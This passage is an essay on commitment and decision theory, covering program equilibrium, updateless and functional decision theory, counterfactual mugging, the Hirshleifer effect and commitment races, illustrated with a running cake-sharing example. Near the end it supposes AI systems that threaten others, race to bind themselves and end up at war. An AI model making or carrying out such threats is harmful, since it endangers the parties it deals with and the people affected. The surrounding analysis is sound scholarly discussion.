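Agent 1 gains nothing by only seeming committed. Parfit (2001) recalls remarking that it would be best for us to appear trustworthy while really looking after our own interests, and Gauthier replying that we are too translucent to get away with it. Gauthier's reason doesn't apply here, because agent 2 can't see agent 1 at all. But that also means there is nobody to deceive, and if agent 1 is only pretending, agent 2 probably is too.

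Treutlein's assumption doesn't depend on who is right about what counts as rational. If agent 1 has changed its decision procedure, it will send its cakes to agent 2 on day two, even if Parfit would call this irrational. If the change fails, the objector can't give agent 1 a reason to send them. Updateless theories try to supply such a reason for agents who never bound themselves. The assumption is therefore much safer for agents who can reliably alter themselves than for agents who need a convincing argument after they have lost.

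### Programs that read each other

Computer programs, unlike farmers, may be able to show each other exactly how they will decide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code. Suppose both of Lewis's prisoners submit a program that leaves the thousand dollars if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise takes it. Both then get a million dollars. A prisoner who submits any other program faces one that takes the thousand, so he gets at most a thousand dollars.

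One extra space in the code of these programs would end the cooperation. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to what the other program does. With a small probability it simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs simply cooperates. Every program above it in the chain then copies that move. If the probability of simply cooperating is 1 percent, this takes a hundred steps on average. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 1 percent of the time with an opponent that never does.

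Adam Kalai and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2010 to commitment devices in general. They proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. If players can make their commitments depend on one another's commitments, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others tried to punish it. Each player commits to doing its part if the others have made the matching commitment, and to punishing them if they haven't. (They all commit at the same time, so the theorem doesn't cover players who race to commit first.)

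Cake agents who exchanged programs on day one could therefore sustain the day-one terms, since each expects 2.2 from them and could secure only 1.5 alone. They could also sustain the swap, which gives them 1.8. Reading each other's programs doesn't help them decide which terms are fair. It also wouldn't be enough to sustain an agreement if an agent could switch off its program on day two.

Di Giovanni and Clifton study players who have private information when they choose their commitments. In their example, one country offers to divide a disputed territory with another, without knowing whether the other's army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The opponent could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then profit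 from a sneak attack. The strong opponent therefore refuses inspection and goes to war.

Conditional commitments solve this problem. The opponent's program reveals its information only if the other program is committed to the agreed division and won't exploit that information. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that players can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives every type of player at least what it could secure under punishment. Earlier work by Françoise Forges had to exclude outcomes that gave someone a reason to lie about their information, because the other players couldn't verify it.

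The theorem wouldn't make the day-one terms achievable if the cake agents exchanged programs only on day two. Agent 1 with a vanilla machine can guarantee itself 1 by sending itself a cake, so the programs can't hold it to 0. Each agent could again expect at most about 1.87, averaged over both flavours. Agents with readable procedures still have to commit before they get the news if they want the full gains.

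Agents also need a way to show that the code they reveal is the code that actually runs. Revealing it may expose private information they wanted to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other fully and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to pass on information that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Commitments may also be hard to find inside a neural network, especially if different developers trained the agents without coordinating. In 2023, neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough to do any of this.

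Agents in distant parts of the universe can't exchange source code. Treutlein describes a related idea, acausal trade, in which agents simulate one another and make their cooperation depend on what they find, but he thinks only superhuman AI systems could do it. Other agents have to rely on their similarity to one another instead of inspecting each other.

### Commitments that almost never come due

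Humans can't bind their later selves by editing their own code, and few hire hitmen to enforce their commitments. Gloor doubts that people would keep to a compromise after finding themselves on the losing side, and he also worries that they wouldn't keep randomised commitments. Because nobody has time to study what every value system in the universe would want, he suggests that people sometimes choose at random which unfamiliar values to explore, with better odds for more common ones. Rare values then get some attention, provided that the people who draw them follow through.

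He considers someone who promises to act only if a die lands on six in five straight rolls, a 1 in 7,776 chance. If a million people make the same promise, about 129 of them will have to keep it. The rest give the intended beneficiaries nothing and never find out whether they would have kept the promise. Someone who would have backed out can therefore always believe that she was committed. But people who think like her would probably have backed out too, including those whose help she was counting on.

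People can learn from their own record with ordinary resolutions. Holton discusses the thought "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future", which can help a smoker refuse a cigarette because each refusal is some evidence that the smoker will refuse the next one. A promise that comes due once in 7,776 times leaves the agent almost no record to learn from.

Gloor calls it superrationalizing when people think they are following one rule for cooperation but are actually guided by another. They may make promises they wouldn't keep, or choose a rule that happens to favour their own values. For instance, people with popular values might decide that it is enough to support whatever benefits most value systems, and assume that everyone else will find this rule just as natural. Their choices are evidence only about others who are guided by the same rule that actually guides them, so they can't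 expect the gains they calculated for the rule they thought they were following.

He recommends careful introspection and a very high level of commitment. He also tentatively thinks it is safer for people to work on priorities they share with others, because they are then less likely to deceive themselves about what they are doing. This would produce smaller gains overall, and agents whose values have little in common with anyone else's would gain the least.

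## If an agent never bound itself, should it act as if it had?

Suppose agent 1 never bound itself by building a device, arranging a fine or rewriting its own code. It is now day two, the machine makes vanilla, and nothing prevents agent 1 from backing out. Some decision theorists think it should send its cakes to agent 2 anyway, because a rational agent follows the policy that looked best before the news, whether or not it committed to that policy. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this as "generalized precommitment", meaning that in certain situations the agent acts as it would have bound itself to act if it had thought of doing so in time.

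### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov published a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging that shows what this view requires. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. After the coin lands tails, Omega explains all this to her and asks for the $100.

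Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars to her, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now paying would simply cost her $100. Kavka's toxin drinker at least has her million when the time comes to drink, but this woman has received nothing and never will. Gauthier's later account lets her keep her money, just as it lets agent 1 back out with a vanilla machine.

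### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory in 2009 on which the woman should pay. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions of it formally. Both treat the agent as an algorithm that receives an input *X*, which is everything it observes, and returns an output *Y*. The world consists of programs, and a utility function *U* scores every combination *E* of histories that these programs might produce. The algorithm also has what Dai calls a mathematical intuition, *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*), which is the probability of *E* if the algorithm were to return *Y* on receiving *X*. When *X* arrives, the algorithm calculates

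$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value.

An ordinary agent would first use *X* to rule out every history in which *X* doesn't occur. Dai's agent keeps those histories in the sum at their original probabilities, and uses *X* only to identify what it is responding to. In the mugging, *X* is the request for $100 after tails. If the algorithm pays in response to this request, it loses $100 in the histories with tails and gains $10,000 in those with heads. The sum is again $4,950, so it pays.

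Dai soon found a flaw in this version. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Copy 1 has to evaluate A and B without knowing what the algorithm returns for copy 2, so it has no reason to prefer either, and both copies may choose A. In the revised version, the algorithm chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input, then follows it. Two of the four possible mappings give the copies different letters. Both copies run the same calculation, so they choose the same one of these two mappings and each win $10.

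The cake agents also have four mappings to choose from. If each assumes the other follows the same mapping with the flavours reversed, their expectations are as follows.

| With the flavour it likes better | With the flavour it likes less | Each agent's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its cake | Keeps its cake | 1.5 |
| Keeps its cake | Sends 1.2 cakes | 2.2 |
| Sends 1.2 cakes | Sends 1.2 cakes | 1.8 |
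| Sends 1.2 cakes | Keeps its cake | 1.1 |

An updateless agent 1 therefore gives its cakes away when the machine makes vanilla, even though it never bound itself. Dai's original version leads to the same choice, because sending the less-liked flavour adds 0.7 whatever the agents do with the other flavour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a related theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. A functional decision theorist thinks of her decision as the output of a function that may run in several places, such as her own head and a predictor's model of her. She asks which output would have the best results if every copy of the function returned it. Dai's essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* treats functional decision theory as a variant of his own theory.

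### Wishing one had been bound

After tails, both an evidential and a causal decision theorist keep the $100. Paying has no good effects and isn't evidence of anything good, because the woman already knows that the coin didn't land heads. Yet both theorists might have wanted to bind themselves beforehand to pay.

Causal and evidential agents would bind themselves under different conditions. A causal agent binds itself only if this can still affect the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes later can change that prediction, so a causal agent has no reason to make one. An evidential agent facing the mugging would bind itself as long as it doesn't know how the coin landed, even if Omega made its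 prediction and tossed the coin years ago. This difference matters a lot for distant partners, because nothing agent 1 does can affect agent 2's commitment, so a causal agent 1 wouldn't bind itself to the day-one terms.

An evidential agent may also wish she had bound herself to refuse a payment. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor finds out whether she has them and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either she has termites or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But a policy of paying doesn't make termites less likely. If 1 percent of houses have termites, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one who would refuse loses $10,000.

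In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it doesn't count against a decision theory that its followers wish they had been bound. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many pieces. No single piece changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so she does better to accept each one, and she loses Eden. In their view, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

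The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that binding, in this debate, turns the agent's later self into an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. So what an agent should bind herself to is a different question from what she should choose if she is still free.

Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that this defence excuses too much, because it would also excuse causal theorists for leaving Newcomb's problem without the million. They too would have committed themselves to taking one box if they could have done so before the prediction. He suggested instead that an agent should follow the plan she would have bound herself to, given her initial beliefs. Cooper and colleagues cite him and a 1989 article by Gauthier for the idea of assessing choices from that earlier standpoint.

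Eve's case supports plans over single choices, but gives less support to paying Omega. Eve ends up with an outcome she hates and could have avoided by stopping after any finite number of pieces. The woman who refuses Omega after tails, by contrast, ends up $100 richer than if she had paid.

### When the coin lands heads elsewhere

An agent in a large universe may have a reason to pay without being updateless. Suppose Omega plays the same game with near-copies of the woman on a billion planets, and the coin lands tails on half of them. Her paying is evidence that the others who see tails also pay $100 each, and that Omega predicted those who see heads would have paid on tails and so gave them $10,000 each. If all of them decide alike and she cares about their money as much as her own, paying is worth an average of $4,950 per planet. She accepts that her own coin landed tails, but she learns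 from this only which kind of planet she is on.

The many pairs of cake agents work the same way. A strawberry lover who cares about her kind everywhere, and already knows the share of vanilla machines, has as much reason to give after learning her own flavour as before. So she needs neither binding nor updatelessness. (An agent who cares only about her own purse still refuses Omega.)

Evidential and updateless agents disagree again when the news is about the whole population. Suppose either 20 or 80 percent of all machines make vanilla, with equal probability. If everyone keeps the day-one terms, each kind expects 2.2 per pair, compared with 1.5 without a compromise. Then everyone learns that the true share is 80 percent. Even with perfect correlation, an evidential strawberry lover now expects her kind to lose 0.8 per pair by giving and to gain only 0.48, so she stops giving. An updateless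 one continues, because strawberry lovers would have done very well if the share had been 20 percent. This is the same situation as the single cake machine, but on the scale of the whole universe. If other regions have a share of 20 percent, the news is only local, and the evidential agent has a reason to keep giving.

News about mathematics can have the same result. In a variant of the mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. It asks for $1,000 if the digit is odd, and pays a million if the digit is even and it predicts that the agent would have paid on odd. Before anybody calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth $499,500. But if the digit is odd, it is odd on every planet, and none of her near-copies receives the million. (If Omega uses different digits on different planets, about half of them will be even and the evidential agent can pay as before.)

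If Treutlein's evidential agents can't bind themselves, his one-off assumption therefore has to rely on their never receiving such sweeping news.

### Doubting where one is

Cooper and colleagues investigate another way that an agent who updates on new information could still follow the policy that was best beforehand. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might work by simulating the agent, who then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about the real person's money. Taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the closed box if she is the simulation, and loses her a thousand dollars if she is real. The expected value of taking one box is therefore $499,500 higher than that of taking both, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box.

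We can apply this to counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by simulating the request. The agent then hears one request whichever way the coin lands, simulated for heads and real for tails, so hearing it doesn't tell her that the coin landed tails. By her current beliefs, paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, which is what the policy was worth before the toss.

Many correlations don't involve exact copies. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does but is less decisive. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

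$$F(p) = \tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3 .$$

Dorothea can treat Theodora as if, on each occasion, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority five times in six and did the opposite one time in six. This produces the same formula. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

This exact method works only for certain polynomials. Cooper and colleagues also develop a more general way of assigning such beliefs, which doesn't need a model with simulations. It applies whenever *F* is differentiable, meaning that the response changes smoothly with the agent's policy. They prove that a causal agent can then always settle on any policy that was best beforehand, though she may also be able to settle on others. If the response can jump suddenly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about her location make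 this possible.

Their main model leaves out observations that would let the agent distinguish one situation from another, so it doesn't directly cover agent 1, but we can still work out what agent 1 would have to believe to send the cakes. Suppose it gave equal probability to being itself with a vanilla machine and to being agent 2 with a strawberry machine, while caring only about agent 1's cake. Sending the cakes would then reduce agent 1's utility by 1 in the first case and raise it by 2.4 in the second, an average gain of 0.7, which is exactly the advantage of the day-one terms over no compromise. But agent 1 knows that it prefers strawberry and that the machine makes vanilla, so a belief that it might be agent 2 looks more like a form of updatelessness than real uncertainty.

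### Accepting a certain loss

In 2019, William MacAskill criticized functional decision theory for violating a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring her should take the best one. In his example, a woman must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the woman to take the right box. She would have left the left box empty if she had expected the woman to take it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the woman is the last person in the universe.

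Taking the left box is the better policy when judged from before the prediction, because it saves $100 at a risk of death far smaller than the risk people accept when they drive to a shop. So a functional decision theorist takes the left box, even though she can see the bomb.

Her defenders answer that people with this policy almost never see a bomb, and that agents who insist on Guaranteed Payoffs do badly in other cases. In a case from Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. In town she knows all the payoffs, and she does better by keeping her money. A hitchhiker who would keep it therefore doesn't get rescued.

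However, the hitchhiker's willingness to pay saves her life, while the woman with the bomb gets nothing in return for her death. Under Gauthier's rule, a commitment lapses once it has made the agent's life worse, so someone who follows the rule can consistently pay the driver and avoid the bomb. Agent 1 with a vanilla machine is closer to the woman with the bomb, though it has much less to lose.

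An agent that has neither bound itself nor changed its character still has to choose a button on day two, and the two views differ on which one it should press. People sometimes dismiss the dispute as verbal because both sides agree that the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, which they think leaves only a disagreement about whether to call the payment rational.

### How far back is "before"?

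An updateless agent also has to decide which earlier beliefs to judge its policy by. Suppose agent 1 knew on day one that vanilla had an 80 percent chance, but the day before thought the chance was equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. Equal weights were a bad deal by its day-one beliefs, so an agent that uses those beliefs refuses to share on these terms. By the earlier beliefs, both flavours were equally likely and equal weights were a good deal, so an agent that uses them gives its cakes away.

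Going back as far as possible isn't obviously an improvement, since few people would want to live by a policy that their childhood beliefs recommended. In the digit of pi case, the agent would also have to reason from a point at which it didn't yet know some mathematics, even though it needs mathematics to evaluate policies. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that anyone has a fully satisfactory way of being updateless, or that updatelessness would drastically improve bargaining.

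Abram Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024) considers the complaint that an updateless agent is stuck with its prior. Suppose the prior gives a high probability to a god who, if the coin lands heads, rewards people who would refuse Omega after tails. The agent then refuses after tails, although it now knows that this god will never reward it. One reader replied that ordinary agents have the same problem, since someone convinced that God rewards people after death for not eating apples will avoid apples all her life. That is true if she never gets evidence against her belief, but if she does, she can start eating apples, whereas the updateless agent keeps acting for the sake of possibilities it has ruled out.

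Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a partial remedy for agents who failed to consider some possibility. In their example, Alice plays a game of chicken against a predictor who moves first. If she would dare in response to a dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. So she adopts a policy of always daring. When the predictor dares anyway, she considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does.

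A closed-minded Alice keeps to her policy and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and then follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. If the probability is above 10 percent, she swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare so that she thinks of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 from a predictor who would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues accept this risk because an Alice who refused to reconsider would be following a policy she no longer thinks was the best one to choose.

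Their remedy would let an agent reopen a compromise after discovering a possibility it had never considered. It wouldn't help agent 1, which knew all along that the machine might make vanilla.

### Ignoring one's own values

In a 2018 post, *UDT is "updateless" about its utility function*, Treutlein asked whether an agent that should ignore what it has learned about the world should also ignore what it has learned about its own values.

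Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives the example of a machine that humans build before they know whether they value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the machine will find out which is true within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out first and then making the right one is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. So far, an updateless machine learns human values just as an ordinary one would.

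Now suppose that if humans value rainbows, they care just as much about rainbows in the world where humans value puppies as in their own, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out first is still worth only 95 on average, so the updateless machine makes rainbows even after it learns that humans love puppies.

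Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a Nash bargain. Their disagreement point is what each would get from a machine that updates normally. In this example neither can gain without the other losing, so the machine does what the humans turn out to value. The method has trouble with hypotheses that are exact opposites, because nothing can benefit both. One reader objected that always making rainbows is correct if people care about both worlds equally. Demski answered that this depends on what the even odds mean. If they describe the preferences themselves, rainbows are the right choice. But if people have definite values they haven't yet identified, a policy that may ignore those values completely serves them poorly.

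The same question affects how much an updateless agent owes its partners. Suppose everyone has always known that the machine makes vanilla, so equal weights never looked attractive to agent 1, even on day one. If agent 1 has to reason as if it didn't yet know its own tastes, it must still consider that it might have turned out to be agent 2. An even chance of being either agent is worth 2.2 under equal weights and 1.8 under the swap, so agent 1 should still give everything away to agent 2, even though it never had any reason to join the compromise.

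That conclusion also depends on how we compare the agents' utilities. Doubling agent 1's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but the swap is then worth 2.4 on average, more than giving everything to agent 2, which is still worth 2.2. So an agent that reasons as if it didn't yet know its own values again faces the problem of choosing weights.

*Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (2021) argues that nothing in standard decision theory justifies updating beliefs in response to evidence while leaving desires fixed. A possibility drops out of an expected-utility calculation if we set its probability to zero or if we stop caring about what happens in it. So the formulas alone don't explain why an agent should set aside what it knows about the coin but keep what it knows about its desires.

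Dai lists the agent's values among the unsolved problems. His utility function scores complete histories of the world, and it cannot express a preference such as "I want the cake to come to me". Humans seem to have many such preferences. Today, someone who expects Omega to copy her tomorrow may care equally about both future copies, but once they exist, each may care mostly about itself.

He also describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. If nobody knows which agents are causal, the causal agents do better. With Lewis's payoffs and 1 percent causal agents, an updateless agent who cooperates expects $990,000 and a causal agent expects $991,000.

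Dai is no longer sure that his theory is on the right track. It assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code and work out how its output relates to what other agents do. Humans can't do this, so a person who decides to act as if she had bound herself has to guess how many others are doing the same.

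## When is it too early or too late to commit?

An agent that intends to bind itself also has to choose when. If the cake agents wait until they know the flavour, they lose the chance to trade one flavour against the other. But they may be stuck with bad terms if they commit before thinking them through.

### Insurance after the forecast

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that true and free information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they sign a contract. Suppose Nadia and Piotr grow grapes in neighbouring valleys. Frost will hit exactly one of the valleys this spring, and both are equally likely to be hit. The grower it spares will earn $10,000 and the other nothing. Both dislike risk, so suppose each one's utility is the square root of their income. Without a contract, each has a one-in-two chance of a utility of 100, so their expected utility is 50. If they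 agree to share, each is certain of $5,000, which gives a utility of about 70.7.

If a forecaster announces which valley the frost will hit before the growers sign, the safe grower has no reason to share. Each grower's prospects, judged from before the announcement, therefore fall back to 50. Each would have given up as much as $2,500 of the shared income to hear the forecast only after signing, because a certain $2,500 is also worth 50. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

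A less reliable forecast does less harm. If it is right nine times in ten, the grower it favours expects 90 without a contract and the other expects 10. Both still gain from a contract that gives the favoured grower 90 percent of whatever they harvest, which is worth 94.9 to that grower and 31.6 to the other. The average is 63.2, which is less than they would have had without the forecast but more than they would have without a contract.

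The harm comes from the order of events. Suppose a grower who hears the warning can cover the vines and save $3,000 worth of grapes. If both growers hear the forecast and never share, each has an expected utility of 77.4, which is better than sharing without a forecast. But if they sign an agreement to share before hearing the forecast, each gets $6,500, for a utility of 80.6.

The cake agents lose less than the growers because they can still agree on a swap after learning the flavour. But Oesterheld concludes that any information that would shift the weights considerably could be harmful. He thinks it would be important to persuade potential partners to become updateless before those partners learn it.

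Another of his examples involves twenty people who think alike and can't communicate. A trillionaire promises a billion dollars to each person who replies to her letter, provided that exactly five of them reply. The best they can do is each reply with a probability of one quarter. Exactly five then reply about 20 percent of the time, so each person has a 5 percent chance of winning. In a second version, each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If they all settle on a rule before turning the letter over, such as that the people with the five lowest numbers reply, five people are certain to win and each person has a 25 percent chance. Someone who has already seen that she is number 12 would get nothing under that rule, so she would prefer the 5 percent chance.

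### Evidence about correlations

Information about correlations is harder to do without, because an agent needs it to judge whether a deal is worthwhile at all. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), works out when an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would pay for it. He measures Alice's influence on Bob by how much more likely she thinks Bob is to cooperate if she does:

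$$d(B \mid A) = P_A(\text{Bob cooperates} \mid \text{Alice cooperates}) - P_A(\text{Bob cooperates} \mid \text{Alice doesn't}).$$

"Influence" here is evidential, not causal. His model also assumes what he calls "no prediction", meaning that nothing Alice does can change what Bob observes or believes about her. Their choices match only because they may reason in similar ways.

Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so that paying is worthwhile if an agent's influence on the other's choice is above one third. Both think this influence is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. If they pay regardless, each loses 10 cents on average. If they find out first and pay only when the influence is 0.5, each gains 25 cents on average, minus whatever it costs to find out. Agents in symmetrical positions like this always want evidence that could change their decision, as long as it is cheap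 enough.

This result assumes that Alice and Bob influence each other equally. Finnveden then corrects that assumption by adding a third agent, Carol. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob and none on Carol. Bob thinks he influences only Carol, and Carol thinks she influences only Alice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

Suppose Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Carol, and Carol influences Alice. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which gets Alice nothing. If she sends it to Carol, who influences her, that is evidence that Bob likewise sends money to the person who influences him, which is Alice. So Alice should help Carol, even though her choice is no evidence about what Carol will do.

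Now suppose that each 0.5 means an even chance of complete influence or none, and that an agent can pay 10 cents to learn which is true of one of these links.

| Alice's policy | Expected spending | Expected receipts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

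Under the second policy, Bob likewise checks whether he influences Carol, and half the time he finds that he doesn't, so he keeps his money. Under the third, he checks whether Alice influences him, so he pays in exactly the cases where her choice mattered. Alice should therefore look for evidence about who can influence her, and evidence about whom she can influence is useful only if it helps her work that out. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him.

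When Alice estimates Carol's influence on her decision, she must not treat that decision as already settled. If she did, nobody would have any influence on it, and she would help no one. Finnveden proves that, under the no-prediction condition, other evidence may raise or lower her estimate of Carol's influence but leaves it unchanged on average.

He also considers an agent that hands its decisions to a successor. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a program, and each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice is considering an updateless program, and there is an even chance that Bob builds one that reasons the same way. Her updateless program would pay, because its choice is strong evidence about its counterpart's. But Alice thinks her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his program does, so she does better by building one that never pays. This means that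 when an evidential agent binds her later self, she does it to benefit from the correlations she has at that moment. If she expects them to weaken as she learns more, she has a reason to commit soon.

Finnveden thinks an agent who hasn't committed can safely learn more if her correlations with others stay the same and she doesn't find out too much about her own bargaining position. He imagines that Alice and Bob each have a 50 percent chance of coming to power. They could agree that whoever does will also serve the other's goals, but they would have to agree before learning who it will be. The growers faced the same problem. Finnveden suspects it isn't very hard to solve, though he doesn't know of a neat algorithm for solving it.

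### When the odds are already tilted

Committing early helps only if the parties start out ignorant, and Gloor doubts that they ever do. He points out that someone who commits because she expects to win can't assume that those who expect to lose will commit too.

The cake example seems to answer him at first, because equal weights remain attractive to both agents over a fair range of odds. But the limits of 62.5 and 70.6 percent assumed that the two agents' decisions match perfectly. Suppose instead that agent 1's commitment raises the probability that agent 2 commits by *r*, and that an agent who hasn't committed always sends itself its cake. The earlier condition for a universe of cake machines then applies, with the probability *p* of vanilla in place of the share of vanilla machines, and agent 1 gains from committing if

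$$r \ge \frac{p}{2.4\,(1-p)} .$$

Agent 2's condition is the mirror image.

| Chance of vanilla | Influence agent 1 needs | Influence agent 2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 55% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 65% | 0.77 | 0.22 |

Uneven odds raise the influence that the less favoured agent needs and, if Gloor is right, also lower the influence it has. At 60 percent, if both agents put their influence at 0.5, agent 2 wants to commit but agent 1 doesn't. Agent 2 can work this out, which leaves it no reason to commit either. The objection is stronger if, as DiGiovanni suspects, decisions correlate mainly among agents who share values. An agent who expects to win would then mostly be matching the decisions of others who expect to win, and it doesn't need their help.

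A tilt that both agents know about is less serious. They can adjust the weights to it, as in the Nash terms when vanilla had a 75 percent chance. They can also commit for a reason that applies to both of them. At 55 percent, agent 1 expects 1.98 from the day-one terms and 1.74 from waiting, while agent 2 expects 2.42 and 1.86. Either agent can see that the terms beat waiting for both of them, and if both commit for that reason, their decisions can still match. Private hunches are harder to handle because neither agent can build the other's hunch into the terms.

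Gloor partly concedes at the end that it may be reasonable to commit now to honouring any commitment that one later concludes it would have been rational to make earlier. This lets an agent postpone the thinking, but the agent will then have to decide which commitments would have been rational when it already knows whether it won.

### Commitment races

Agents may rush to commit before each other, as well as before new information arrives. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each driver wants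 to commit before the other.

Being first in this sense depends on who learns about whom before committing, and has little to do with clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Two agents who commit without knowing about each other can therefore both commit to not yielding, like drivers in a game of Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

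They can do this without wanting to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a little while and then each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up at war. Ruth and Tom could have the same problem dividing $10 if Tom could use at most $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ruth $6.67 and Tom $3.33, because the most she could get is twice the most he could get. If Ruth commits to the second rule and Tom to the first, their demands add up to $11.67, so they get nothing.

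Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this danger, because the pressure to commit works against the thinking that would reveal it. The agents would be better off collectively if they learned more first, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the other. Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks they could be more common among machines. People can seldom make themselves carry out a threat, whereas a machine might only need to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and luckily for everyone, she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to commit to anything.

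A reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent can escape such influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. That left the more modest claim that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposal could keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. Ruth and Tom would then lose something over the disputed $1.67, but not the whole $10.

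Parties who can communicate could also agree that no commitment binds until a waiting period has passed. Each would then confirm or withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others have done. But the end of the waiting period might start another race to commit.

### Learning without giving way

Soto treats commitment races as one case of a general trade-off. A driver who watches her opponent and then responds optimally will never crash, but an opponent who knows this can refuse to swerve and win. If her action doesn't depend on his, he can't exploit her this way, but she may crash into him if he was never going to swerve. Thinking about the opponent is also a rough way of observing him, so she might work out that he is certain not to swerve and wish she hadn't found out.

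Soto points out that if she learns everything and then decides which facts to use, she only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on the facts, an opponent can take advantage of that too, and if it doesn't, she is simply being updateless.

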